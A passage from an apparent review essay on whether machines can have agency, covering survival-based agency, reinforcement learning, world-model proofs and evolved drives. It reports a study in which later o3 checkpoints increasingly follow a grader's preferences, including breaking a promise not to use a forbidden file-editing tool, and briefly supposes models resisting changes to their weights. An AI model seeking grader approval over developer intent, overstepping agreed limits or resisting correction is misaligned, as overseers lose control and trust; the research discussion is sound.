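Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, likewise limit even minimal agency to living things, and attribute a machine's apparent agency to the people who made it. They ask whether an artificial system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded. This question doesn't arise for an organism, because it has to find food and avoid being eaten, and it can fail.

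The coin game is a problem for the view that an artificial system's goals are borrowed from people, because the developers wanted the system to collect coins and it runs right instead. Jaeger could call this a fault in a tool, just as a clock that runs fast doesn't have the goal of being early. But the system can skilfully avoid every hazard on its way to the wrong place, whereas a fast clock doesn't get past obstacles in order to be early. So the system's goal isn't borrowed from anyone, and the critics have a stronger argument if they say that it has nothing at stake.

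Jaeger also argued in 2023 that algorithms cannot handle ambiguous situations, because everything in their world is already well defined. This argument has become less convincing. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, a language model reasons about what kind of test it is in, based on the evidence it has, and then acts on its best guess. However, a system could handle ambiguity very well and still have no goals of its own in Jaeger's sense.

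### Agency as a stake in survival

Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, try to make the idea of a stake precise by comparing natural and artificial systems on computing power, social interactions and agency. They find that artificial systems have a lot of computing power but little agency, and they explain this "agency gap" by the fact that artificial systems don't maintain themselves. An organism must act to keep existing, whereas people can copy, pause or reset a program without any loss to it.

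In the formal version, V measures how far a system is from breaking down, and J is the expected total of V over some period. A system's agency is how sensitive J is to the system's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. Suppose V is 1 while a robot works and 0 once it has failed for good. If the robot lasts 100 hours when it returns to its charger and 5 hours when it doesn't, J is either 100 or 5, so J depends heavily on the robot's policy.

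Now suppose the owner keeps a backup and instantly restores the robot whenever it fails. J is then 100 whatever the robot does, so the robot's agency falls to zero, although nothing inside it has changed. A patient on life support who is dictating a novel would also have almost no agency. The formula measures how precarious a system's existence is. That is relevant to Deacon's question of whether anything can go better or worse for the system, but it poorly predicts what the system will try to do.

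Pezzulo and Levin want to close the gap between machines and organisms by developing machines' abilities in the order in which life developed them. They accept that some existing machines are intelligent, in the sense that they can reach a goal in different ways. But organisms had to look after themselves from the start and developed more advanced abilities later, whereas machine learning often treats autonomy as something to add at the end. Language models learn mainly from data that people have selected, and designers often shape the rewards in reinforcement learning.

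Pezzulo and Levin write that the challenge is "not to copy life, but perhaps to continue it", and their programme has five principles. A machine should be autonomous from the beginning, grow out of active parts, keep rebuilding itself, exploit physical constraints, and use signals that let the goals of the whole guide its parts. Engineers have already partly implemented some of these. For instance, modular robots can assemble themselves, but someone else has to manufacture the modules.

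They also concede that autonomy comes before everything else in organisms "but not necessarily in artificial systems", which weakens the case for starting with it. A cell that didn't maintain itself wouldn't survive to learn anything, but a company can maintain a computer while the model on it learns. The remaining argument is that autonomous machines would be more robust and adaptable, which engineers would have to show by building some.

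Such machines would also be harder to oversee. Pezzulo and Levin point out that it is unclear how anyone could reliably evaluate or control a machine that keeps changing both its program and its hardware. Its parts might even stop serving the whole, as cancer cells do.

### Agency from reward

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a lower standard, which some existing machines meet. He argues that any system that learns to match its outputs to its inputs, including an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, meets the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But this kind of training, called supervised learning, only improves a system's outputs for individual inputs. Reinforcement learning also takes into account what an output leads to. For example, a game-playing system can learn to open a door because there is a coin behind it, even though opening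 the door earns no reward itself. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not.

A supervised system could also learn to open the door, by copying a player who does. In principle the two systems could end up with identical weights, so calling only one of them an agent makes agency depend on training history. Defenders of the distinction can say that this history explains why each system opens doors, one because of what opening them achieved and the other because its examples included it. That difference is real, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what either system will do next.

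Language models first learn to predict the next word of human text, which is close to supervised learning, and many then go through reinforcement learning. If Butlin is right, such a model becomes an agent partway through training, when it already has much of its knowledge. It is hard to say how many rewards this would take, so there may well be borderline cases.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers another standard that machines could meet, defining an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A system that had learned to open doors purely by trial and error would qualify only if it also had such a model.

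### What long tasks require

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a machine needs a model of its world if it is to be good at many long tasks. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a particular action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

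√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent pairs of goals and observing which it chooses. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 presses, either at most k openings or more than k. If a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards, the door must open on about 30% of presses.

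For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 steps would determine the probability to within 0.07.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no model, because even its perfect choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The difference between planners and simple mechanisms that respond only to the present error is gradual, though, because the formula's guarantee becomes useful only as tasks get longer. With P = 0.5, a perfect agent and goals of two steps, the probability inferred from the agent's choices could be off by as much as 0.71, whereas always guessing 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5.

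Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The result comes much closer than Conant and Ashby's theorem to showing that a good controller must contain a predictive model. The proof covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim. The proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because it assumes the goal is given to the agent, it also can't establish whether long training gives a machine goals of its own.

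### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, report evidence that training can change what a model pursues. A model can earn reward by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will score highly. The two approaches look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

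To separate them, the team took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the grader preferred one style of code and another party preferred the opposite. The other party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The team trained a second version on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two versions then wrote in different styles, each matching its own grader's preference, beliefs about the grader caused the difference.

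Later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later copies were not simply more obedient to whatever the documents described. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. The team had first tested the method on models it had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it did less well with the model trained to please users.

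In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. This time, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed in the documents about whether finishing the task or being honest mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
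|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the system's belief about what the grader rewarded grew from 16 percentage points in the early copy to 78 in the late copy. The late copy wasn't simply less honest, since it broke fewer promises than the early copy when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This partly answers Soto and Sonnenschein's question about who judges an artificial system's success, because an experiment can show whose judgement the system's behaviour follows.

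This is also better evidence of a represented goal than anything a thermostat does. As with the rats, the experimenters changed what the system had learned, did so outside the task, and then watched what it did. But these experimenters changed what earns approval, whereas Adams and Dickinson changed what the reward was worth. A closer parallel would be to teach the model that scores no longer affect anything.

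Such a test might also distinguish reward-seekers that value approval as an end in itself from those that seek it to protect some further goal, for example by avoiding changes to their weights. The present method can't tell the two apart, but the second kind should stop seeking approval once scores have no consequences.

Reinforcement learning in more varied environments may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, according to a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. Suppose that each of 1,000 rounds of training adds 1 point to a trick that works only in that round's environment, and 0.1 to reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which starts 20 points behind. Reward-seeking ends with 80 points however many environments there are, while each trick ends with 200 points if there are five environments and only 20 if there are 50.

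A strategy that is rarer at the start needs a greater variety of environments to win. If the general strategy began 90 points behind, it would need more than 100 environments. In the model in *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. But doing what the developers intend also works in many environments, as long as the grader is accurate, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work. The outcome also depends on how often the grader makes mistakes and what the model was inclined to do beforehand.

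### The analogy with evolved drives

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but the animals themselves want food, warmth and mates. If training is like natural selection, artificial systems should come to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, and should continue to pursue them even when they no longer accompany it. The system that ran right and the bacterium that swims towards MeAsp both fit this prediction well.

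The analogy also suggests how planning could grow out of simple reactions. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes a hypothetical game-playing system that starts with fixed responses, such as jumping when a missile approaches. If the height of its jump varies between levels, it learns to test the jump and adjust. When the rules combine in too many ways to memorise, it has to experiment, and it needs an internal standard to tell which experiments went well. Experimenting in a model of the game is safer than experimenting in the game itself, so the system develops a model and eventually plans.

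The essay says its details are probably wrong. But each step in its story improves on the one before, as a gradualist would expect. The story also explains why the internal standard might match the reward only roughly.

*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (2026) tested one part of such a sequence in a simulated arm. The controller learned when to react to errors and when to act on predictions, but only if the number of recent errors it used was above a threshold. This is another case of a small change in a quantity making a new capacity possible. But the designers had built in both ways of controlling the arm, so the experiment doesn't show prediction developing from reaction.

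Our ancestors evolved regulation of the body first and language last, whereas a language model starts with language. Before it receives any reward, it has learned to predict text in which people want things, make plans, break promises and take exams. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen patterns the model has already learned, so it doesn't have to build goal-seeking from simple reactions. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, which its author offers as "watercooler talk", argues that reinforcement learning affects a model's weights in a qualitatively different way from the earlier training and mainly changes the model's propensities.

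The tendencies a model learns from text can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose it does a task honestly nine times out of ten, cheats once, and earns the same reward either way. Training then reinforces honesty nine times as often as cheating. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect. An early difference in human text, or in how developers prepare the model, could influence its later goals more than anything resembling a drive.

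The analogy fits reward-seeking worst. No animal before humans could aim to satisfy natural selection, because none had a concept of it. A language model can learn from text about graders and how companies train models, so it can aim to satisfy the process that shapes it. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour using only documents about what its grader preferred.

Survival may also have a different place among a machine's goals. In a cell, self-maintenance comes first, and the pursuit of food serves it. A language model does not need to maintain itself, because people store its weights and supply its electricity whatever it does. If a model tried to prevent people from changing it, one likely reason would be that the change threatened some other goal it already had, in which case self-preservation would have come after that goal.
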